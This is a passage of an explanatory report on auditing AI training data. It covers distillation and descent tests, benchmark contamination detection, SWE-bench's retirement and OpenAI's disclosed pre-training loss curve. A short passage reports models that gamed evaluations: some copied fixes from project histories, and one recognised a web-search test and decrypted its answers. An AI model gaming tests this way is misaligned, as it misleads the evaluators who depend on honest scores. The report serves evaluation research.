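The best-known sign that a model was trained on another model's output is that it misidentifies itself. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek's New AI Model Thinks It's ChatGPT* (2024) reported that DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. Such an answer is good evidence that the training data contained text written by or about ChatGPT, but any large web crawl would include some of the huge number of ChatGPT conversations people have posted online since late 2022.

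A model calling itself ChatGPT is stronger evidence of distillation if models trained only on the web rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that 90% of models distilled from ChatGPT make it and 45% of other recent models do. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which would raise a 30% probability of distillation to 46%. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. A correct answer is even less informative, because developers can teach a model its own name with a few examples.

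Similar style is also ambiguous evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. Models have recognisable habits, so a check based on forty one-word answers can often identify them. But a new model might share an older one's habits because its developer trained on the older model's outputs (distillation), because both learned from the same web pages, or because annotators at both companies preferred the same kind of answer. Traits can also pass between models through data that looks innocuous, so a difference in style does not rule out distillation.

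To test whether a model was trained on another model's output, evaluators can look for arbitrary habits the two share rather than general polish. A habit like the "Good luck!" in the K2 team's synthetic programming tasks is stronger evidence than frequent bullet points, especially if models trained on web text from the same period lack it. Habits found in long agent transcripts are probably better evidence still, since people post far fewer of those than ordinary chats, and a model is therefore less likely to have learned the habits from the web.

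A watermark allows a more rigorous test. The developer of the original model uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model choose green ones slightly more often. A model trained on its outputs tends to pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this preference is detectable with a low false positive rate even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. The evaluator needs only the key and query access to the suspected copy. Here too, a crawler could have collected the text from public web pages, but that would hardly explain a strong trace unless watermarked text had become very common. The original developer's account records may be better evidence, since they would show whether someone had requested outputs on a large scale.

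### Tests of descent

A developer can also start from another model's weights and continue training. This differs from distillation and is easier to test for. A shared tokenizer doesn't prove that this happened, because a developer can reuse another model's vocabulary without using its weights, as Meta did with part of OpenAI's vocabulary for Llama 3.

An evaluator who has both models' weights can check whether the models were trained independently, using a test from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues. Units within a layer of a neural network can swap places without changing what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. If two models' training starts from separate random numbers, there is no reason for the tenth unit in one to resemble the tenth unit in the other. The evaluator measures how well the units match in their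 original order, then shuffles one model's units many times, measuring again each time. If the models are independent, the chance that the original order matches better than all of 999 shuffles is 1 in 1,000.

As with a canary, the test's false positive rate comes from known randomness, so it holds even if both models trained on identical web text. Zhu and colleagues correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. But the test cannot detect distillation if the second model started from its own random weights.

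*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for closed models that compares the next tokens two models choose for the same prompts. If the two agree much more often than unrelated models do, one was probably derived from the other. In benchmarks of models with at most 4 billion parameters, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. Its accuracy depends on which unrelated models are used for comparison. If they are older than the suspected copy and were trained on much less AI-written text, ordinary web data could make two independent models look related.

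## Checking whether test questions leaked into training

Developers use benchmarks to report how capable their models are. Most benchmarks are public sets of questions that a crawler can collect like any other text. One reason for evaluators to check whether a model trained on these questions is that leaked questions inflate scores. If a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score about 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) mixed known numbers of copies of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, into the pre-training data of models of several sizes, and found that scores rose with contamination.

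Contamination also indicates how carefully a developer curated its data. Developers know which benchmarks they will report and can download the files, so removing exact copies is one of the easier filtering jobs. A developer that left whole test files in its data may well have been careless about material nobody would look for. Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies they scored had adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test data, so outsiders have to look for signs of it themselves.

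### The order of the questions

Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should find that order no more probable than any other, but a model that did may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The evaluator joins the questions into one long text, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled *m* times. Then:

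p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is more probable than the original, p = 1/100 = 0.01. A model that had never trained on the benchmark would produce this result only 1% of the time, no matter how predictable the questions are.

Very small p-values require a huge number of shuffles. A faster version divides the benchmark into, say, 50 groups of neighbouring questions. For each group, the evaluator subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. The evaluator then uses a t-test across the groups to check whether the average difference is above zero.

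Oren and colleagues tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model after adding ten test sets to its training data. The faster version gave p-values of about 2 × 10^−11 or lower for the seven sets that appeared at least ten times, but it missed the three that appeared once. In further trials, detection became reliable at about four copies. A negative result therefore doesn't rule out a single copy.

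The order test can only detect copies that keep the published order. It can also give false alarms if that order is not arbitrary. The researchers suspected this problem in at least 14 of the 57 subject files in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. As a negative control, they ran the test on a model trained only on biomedical papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to open models with about 7 billion parameters and flagged several multilingual benchmarks in all of them except the base Gemma model. That exception makes a false alarm less likely, because a naturally predictable order would probably have affected Gemma too.

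These results concern old models, and few closed models now return the probabilities that the test requires.

### Fresh questions matched to an old test

An evaluator with query access can write new questions that resemble the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests these models had partly memorised GSM8k.

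Frontier models showed little or no drop on the new problems, but GSM8k may still have been in their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have removed GSM8k from the training data for that model alone. The researchers think that strong models learn arithmetic well enough to solve new problems whether or not the old ones leaked. The comparison therefore measures score inflation better than it detects leakage.

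The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets, but this is weaker evidence of equal difficulty because such old models solve few of these problems.

New variants of a test question can be easy to make. Willison (2026), who popularised asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, describes how Dylan Castillo checked whether developers had trained for this request. Castillo asked seven models to draw 48 combinations of animals and vehicles, three times each. No model drew a pelican on a bicycle significantly better than its drawings of pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles would predict.

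### Telling leakage from a harder test

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test of 1,000 questions and 84% on a new test of the same size. The standard error of the difference is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. The 6-point drop is four times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the old questions leaked or the new ones are harder.

To find out which, the evaluator can give both tests to control models that cannot have trained on the old one. If the new test is harder, their scores should fall too. However, the same increase in difficulty costs a model more points at 70% than at 90%, so it is better to compare scores as log odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). Suppose the controls average 70% on the old test and 64% on the new one:

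fall in the controls' log odds = ln(0.70 / 0.30) − ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.27

expected log odds for the suspected model = ln(0.90 / 0.10) − 0.27 ≈ 1.93

Log odds of 1.93 correspond to a score of 87.3%. Greater difficulty therefore explains 2.7 of the 6 points and leaves 3.3 unexplained. An evaluator who subtracted the controls' 6-point drop would have concluded there was no leakage. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the controls.

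| Controls, old test → new test | Expected score on the new test | Unexplained drop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% → 70% | 90.0% | 6.0 points | Leakage |
| 70% → 64% | 87.3% | 3.3 points | Both, or difficulty alone |
| 70% → 58% | 84.2% | 0.2 points | A harder test |

With only one control model, the unexplained 3.3 points have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a difference in difficulty could still explain the whole gap between the suspected model's two scores. Most of that uncertainty comes from those two scores, so adding questions would reduce it more than adding control models.

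Good controls are hard to find. Models older than the test can't have trained on its questions, but they are usually much weaker, which is a problem because the calculation assumes that extra difficulty lowers every model's log odds equally. Recent open models are better if the evaluator can search their training data for the old test.

### Questions from before and after the cutoff

Some benchmarks add new questions every year, so the evaluator doesn't have to write any. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2024 problems may have been in the pre-training data of the models studied, but the 2025 problems appeared after the cutoff. If a model scores much lower on problems published after its cutoff than on earlier ones, leakage is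 one possible explanation.

However, AIME has only 30 problems a year, so for a model that scores about 80%, the difference between two years has a margin of error of about 20 points. One year's problems may also be harder than another's. Comparing two models with cutoffs a year apart helps separate difficulty from leakage, because a change in difficulty should affect both models in the same year, while leakage should make each model's score fall after its own cutoff. Post-training data may also be newer than the stated cutoff.

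### Recalled answers and marker strings

Evaluators can also test whether a model can recite a benchmark. For example, they can give it a question with a necessary number removed, since a model that has never seen the original can only guess the published answer.

Some benchmark files contain a canary, a marker string that developers are supposed to search for so they can exclude the file from training. The practice began in 2022 with BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. According to *Reasons to care about canary strings*, models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary. The canary must therefore have been in their training data, but it also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so this doesn't prove that the test questions were there too.

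It does prove that the developer failed to remove every document containing the marker. That may not have been careless if the developer filtered out the test questions another way. A Google employee replied to the post that Google filters by the text of the questions, which also catches copies without a marker, but that they would personally use both methods.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

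The best-documented recent case of leakage involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task gives the model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check its fix. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

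One reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%), all of which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had selected difficult tasks. The faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name.

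A model can pass a faulty test if it trained on the original fix, so leakage helps a model more when tests are faulty. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model correctly recalled which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced a parameter that the hidden tests required.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. GPT-5.2 reproduced the substance of one fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the correct fixes, OpenAI also checked that it hadn't revealed them to the other models.

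This is strong evidence that the models trained on the fixes, but not that anyone trained on the benchmark file. The fixes are in public code repositories, which developers have good reason to use. The ID used to prompt Gemini also contains the number of the original code change on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned the link between the two from GitHub. The scores are inflated either way, but training on popular repositories is much weaker evidence of careless curation than training on the test itself.

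OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, partly because the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, this time because of faulty tasks rather than leakage. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that reviewers working with AI agents found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and that engineers found 249. An outside audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best score had reached 80.3%, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks, whether through lax tests, guesswork or knowledge of the original fix.

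Models can also find answers during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a model that sometimes recognised a web-search test and decrypted its answers. Such cases inflate scores but don't show whether the questions were in the training data, so evaluators checking for contamination should turn off web access and remove project histories.

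Since February, no developer seems to have retired a major benchmark because its questions leaked into training data. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Paraphrased copies

Developers usually look for leaked questions by matching strings, as the K2 team did with overlaps of eight tokens. A GSM8k problem begins "James writes a 3-page letter to 2 different friends twice a week" and asks how many pages that makes in a year. Suppose a synthetic dataset contains this problem: "Every Monday and Friday, Ana posts three sheets to each of her two cousins. What is her annual total?" The answer is still 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624, but the two problems share no string of eight tokens, so the K2 team's method would miss the duplicate. Such duplicates can arise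 when a model rewrites web text or when two people independently think of the same exercise.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of all the instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1% sample of its base training data. The researchers compared the embeddings of whole passages and test questions to find pairs with similar meanings, then had a language model judge whether each pair was equivalent. They found equivalents for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked, although Olmo's developers had tried hard to remove duplicates.

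They then fine-tuned the model on paraphrased versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on that half and by just as much on the other half, while its score on a related benchmark barely changed. A comparison with fresh, matched questions would have missed the leak, because the model had improved at that whole style of question. The paper recommends also reporting a different benchmark from the same field. This is sensible but can still miss leakage, since training on paraphrased MBPP exercises also raised scores on another coding benchmark.

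A developer can search for leaked test questions more thoroughly than string matching allows. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact overlap, near-duplicates and similar meaning. An evaluator might reasonably ask any developer which of these comparisons it made.

### Legitimate practice on similar tasks

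Developers may also train on the kind of task a benchmark contains without using any of its questions, for example by adding multiple-choice exams to the pre-training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) show that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't regard it as malpractice. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, the differences shrank to about half a point.

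On two other benchmarks, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorised questions would not easily explain this. A newer model's higher score may therefore come from more practice with the format rather than better data overall. Giving the models the same fine-tuning before comparing them is a good way to check, but the evaluator needs the weights or a fine-tuning service.

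Leakage may also affect benchmarks in general less than the worst cases suggest. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks it examined no longer separated the leading models well. Expert-curated benchmarks kept separating them for longer, but keeping the test data private made no clear difference.

### Leakage through reinforcement learning

Benchmark questions can also enter training as reinforcement learning tasks. The search of Olmo 3's data found exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in its reinforcement learning dataset, even though Olmo's developers reported scores on that benchmark. Tests based on the probability of a text detect this poorly, because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts and does not directly train the model to predict a given text. Tao and colleagues added half the questions from several benchmarks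 to the reinforcement learning data of two 7-billion-parameter models. Perplexity distinguished them from the other half with average AUCs of 0.51 and 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Their own method, Self-Critique, relies on the tendency of reinforcement learning to narrow a model's range of solutions. The evaluator asks the model to solve a problem, then shows it the solution and asks for a different one. For each answer, they record the entropy at every token, a measure of how uncertain the model was about what to write next:

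H = −Σ p ln p

The entropy is 0.06 if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.69 if it gives each 50%. When the two answers have very similar sequences of entropies, the method flags the problem as leaked, because the model has probably stuck to a practised way of answering.

Self-Critique reached an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on the other, which is too low to judge whether any single question leaked. The method also requires access to token probabilities, though those of the three most likely tokens at each step are nearly enough. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for signs of contamination in a model's internal layers and reports better results than output-based methods, but it requires access to the model's weights.

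## Judging the quality of pre-training

Pre-training has one objective, predicting the next token, and log-perplexity on unseen text directly measures how well a model meets it. Most other measures also depend on what happens after pre-training. A benchmark score, for example, depends on how post-training taught the model to use its knowledge and on how long the model may reason before it answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that log-perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning. He calls it an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

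Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress on this measure is the key to understanding advances in AI. The paper treats a language model as a compressor. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, a program using the model can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. A model can compress unfamiliar text well only if it has learned patterns that hold beyond its training data, such as grammar, facts and the way programs work.

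A company's own code is a good source of unfamiliar text because crawlers can't reach it. According to Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team preferred the loss on held-out internal code to public benchmarks because models had often trained on the benchmark questions or close variants.

Developers of closed models rarely published their losses, so outsiders long had to infer the quality of pre-training from benchmark scores and estimates of computing power. Suppose an evaluator learns that a developer used 20,000 chips for 100 days, and assumes that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The run then took about 7 × 10^25 operations. This is a rough measure of the effort put into pre-training, but a developer can waste computing power on bad data or a badly tuned run. Benchmarks measure results, but they don't separate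 the effects of pre-training from those of later stages.

### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. The last is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

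| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The differences look small, but they apply to every token, and a program or a proof may run to thousands of tokens. But nobody has a good theory of which abilities appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects reactions to the disclosure, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

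The post also points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. Benchmark scores rose a great deal in those years, so an outsider who judged pre-training by them would have thought it was improving steadily, when its loss was barely improving.

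The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures, meeting at a breakpoint in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

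The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration itself. The earlier rate, 0.022, is so small that a slight change in it would greatly alter the ratio. If it had been 0.039, the later rate would be only four times as high. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR's range is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The earlier line also doesn't show a change of pace. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08, more than the line's total fall from late 2022 to February 2026.

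OpenAI's disclosure is much better than most statements in system cards. It names the models and gives quantities, but outsiders can't check the figures because they have neither the base models nor the test code. One reason to believe the figures is that they barely change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which hardly flatters OpenAI. Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

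### Correcting for the tokenizer

Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anyone who has the text can make the correction by converting the loss to bits per byte. Dividing the loss per token by the average number of bytes per token gives the loss per byte, and dividing that by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts it from natural units, called nats, to bits:

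bits per byte = loss per token / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Take two invented models tested on the same text:

| Model | Loss per token, in nats | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.60 / (4.0 × 0.693) = 0.216 |
| B | 0.64 | 4.4 | 0.64 / (4.4 × 0.693) = 0.210 |

Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B predicts the text better. B's tokens are longer, so each one contains more text to predict, but the same text splits into fewer of them. For a file of one million bytes, A would make 250,000 predictions with a total loss of 150,000 nats, while B would make about 227,000 with a total loss of about 145,000 nats.

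The same arithmetic shows how much a change of tokenizer could distort OpenAI's chart. If the newer tokenizer fits 2% more bytes into each token of this code, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.91 × 1.02, or about 0.93. That increase of 0.02 equals nearly a year's progress at the earlier rate, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer change is a poor explanation for the drop in loss in 2026, because GPT-5 still had GPT-4o's distinctive Chinese tokens. OpenAI would have to have switched again around February, this time to shorter tokens.

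An evaluator can estimate the size of the effect by running OpenAI's published tokenizers on public code. The result would be approximate, since OpenAI's own code may use different languages and conventions. The evaluator could calculate the effect exactly if OpenAI published the number of bytes and tokens in its test set.

### Explanations for the faster fall

Part of the acceleration could come from the test itself. Don't Worry About the Vase reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog expresses doubt about this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

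A small sample causes less random error when every model predicts the same files, because an unusually hard file raises all the losses together and its effect mostly cancels out when an evaluator compares two models. Suppose the difference between two models varies from file to file with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 200 files, the standard error of the average difference is 0.05 / √200, or about 0.0035. Even with 20 files it is only about 0.011, far too small to explain a fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The greater risk is that the sample represents a narrow kind of text.

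Ord raised a version of this problem too, noting that OpenAI measured its models on code and that developers have trained recent models on more code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) declined to rank their experimental models by loss on a fixed dataset because they were varying the training data. A model trained on data that happens to resemble the test text gets a lower loss without necessarily being better at anything else.

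Some evidence suggests that this effect is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on three collections of text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs: web pages, code and a miscellaneous mix. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted web pages well too. OpenAI's models may differ from these, especially if OpenAI has prioritised the kind of code its own engineers write, but an evaluator should probably treat most of the fall as real.

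If it is real, it needs an explanation, because pre-training normally gives diminishing returns. Researchers often describe the loss with a scaling law:

loss = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

Here *C* is the computing power used, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and *A* and α are constants fitted to experiments. Suppose the removable part of a model's loss is 0.40 and α is 0.05. Ten times as much computing power lowers the removable part to 0.357, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.318. The second step takes ten times as much additional computing power as the first and lowers the loss by slightly less. The loss therefore falls faster only if computing power grows faster than before, or if better data and methods lower the loss further for the same computing power.

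One possibility is that research has sped up. Pachocki predicts an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training, possibly as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI to contribute to them. But a forecast of future advances doesn't explain a change in February 2026.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane rival account, in which delayed research and spare computing power arrived together. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three or four months, which would have left time for another increase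 in scale. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

This account fits the timing well and explains both the flat years and the steep ones. If it is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the delayed ideas and the spare chips, whereas if research has permanently sped up, the fall should continue at roughly the new rate. Outsiders can check this if OpenAI keeps publishing. The unreleased model on OpenAI's chart has an even lower loss, but one more model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, since a backlog might take several models to clear.

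Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in response to Pachocki, which allows a partial comparison. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up after a delay. But a delay at OpenAI would not explain any acceleration at Anthropic, so a shared cause may also be involved. Because the two companies used different test sets, the curves don't show which has the better base model.

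### Separating pre-training from post-training

GPT-4o and o3 show how far a model can improve without better pre-training. Lorica reports that their pre-training losses were roughly the same, but that they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The leading models have gained about 16.6 points a year on the ECI, so the 22-point gap is equivalent to about 16 months of progress.

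Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Some of it may come from the extra text o3 writes while reasoning. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written reasoning over the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. An evaluator could partly separate them by giving both models the same output token limit and measuring how much of the gap remains. None of these changes would appear in the loss, since OpenAI says a model's chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce its perplexity.

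Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, which had less review than METR's usual reports, three METR researchers suggested a reason. Models can improve by predicting text better or by making better use of many output tokens, for example to check their work or try a second approach. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both kinds of improvement raise the scores. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

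On this view, OpenAI's capability scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models made better use of their output, and in 2026 more because their predictions improved. For the trend to have stayed straight, gains from better use of output would have had to slow at about the time gains from better prediction sped up. That would be a convenient coincidence, and METR presents the idea only as a possible explanation.

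*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's rate of progress on ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while its loss was almost flat. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test where models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. These observations fit the idea that post-training, rather than pre-training, caused the earlier acceleration.

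Outsiders can estimate the contribution of post-training more systematically when they have the weights of the base models. Ivanov corrected the 19 models' losses for differences between tokenizers and fitted this equation:

ECI score = *a* + *b* × base model's log-perplexity + *c* × release date

The constant *c* is the yearly rise in scores among models with equally good base models. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that gain came without any improvement in the loss. The equation fitted the data well (R² = 0.90), and the result hardly changed when Ivanov used web pages rather than code.

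The 52% includes more than post-training, because the release date stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, including how long models reason and any improvement in the base models that the loss missed. With only 19 models, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Still, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the measurement on new open-weight models. The main caveat is that models with later training cutoffs have a small advantage on recent text.

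Kaplan makes a similar point about Anthropic's own models, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning made them much more capable with almost no change in the loss. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on the loss, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that the loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica mentions another worry, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

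The objection about gaming also applies to judging quality, but the incentive is reversed. A developer facing a limit wants its loss to look high. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. A developer that wants credit for good pre-training wants its loss to look low, and could add text resembling the test set to the training data. The best protection is for an evaluator to choose the test text after training has finished and have the developer run the measurement. That would require the developer's cooperation but not access to the weights.

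### What a low loss leaves unknown

A model can have a low average loss and still have large gaps in its knowledge. If Bengali makes up 0.1% of the tokens in a test set, doubling a model's loss on Bengali from 1.5 to 3.0 would raise its average loss by only 0.0015, which nobody would notice. OpenAI's test set is code, so it is even less informative about Bengali law. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this problem called Paloma. It measures a model's fit to 546 separate domains of English and code, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages, because the result on one kind of text may not apply to others. Ivanov's results suggest that measuring domains separately is worthwhile, since losses on the three broad collections agreed closely but losses on the individual datasets within them did not always agree as well. An evaluator interested in Bengali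 law would need a Bengali legal test set, scored in bits per byte.

Bias can lower the loss, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting text as people wrote it. If most web pages refer to judges as "he", a model that gives "he" a higher probability than "she" will predict those pages better than one that gives them equal probability. A developer that removed prejudiced pages might end up with a slightly higher loss on ordinary web text, and an evaluator who looked only at the loss would count this against the developer.

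The loss also doesn't show whether the developer had a legal right to the data. Pirated books are well-edited text, and training on them may well improve a model's predictions of other books. A loss curve would not have revealed the shadow libraries that came to light in the lawsuits against Meta and Anthropic.

Finally, a falling loss doesn't show how the developer achieved it. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. If GPT-6.2 took a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4, its lower loss might reflect only a larger budget. If it took only ten times as much, OpenAI must have improved its data or methods considerably.

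Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and methods using public materials. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published model recipe, including the architecture and training settings. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in data had the same effect as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power, compared with 3.7-fold for recipes. This suggests that curation accounts for much of the progress in pre-training. But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, which a single modern chip could complete in about seven hours. Both data and recipes can behave differently at larger scales, as small-model tests of filters have shown.

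Only the developer knows the equivalent figures for a frontier model, and even reviewers who see them may be unable to publish them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

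## Judging human annotation

Annotation has no single score comparable to log-perplexity. An evaluator who can see the labels can measure how often annotators agree with one another, with experts, and with answers known in advance. Outsiders almost never see the labels for closed models, so they have to gather evidence from public datasets, workers, lawsuits and leaks, or try to work backwards from the model's output.

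### Agreement and chance

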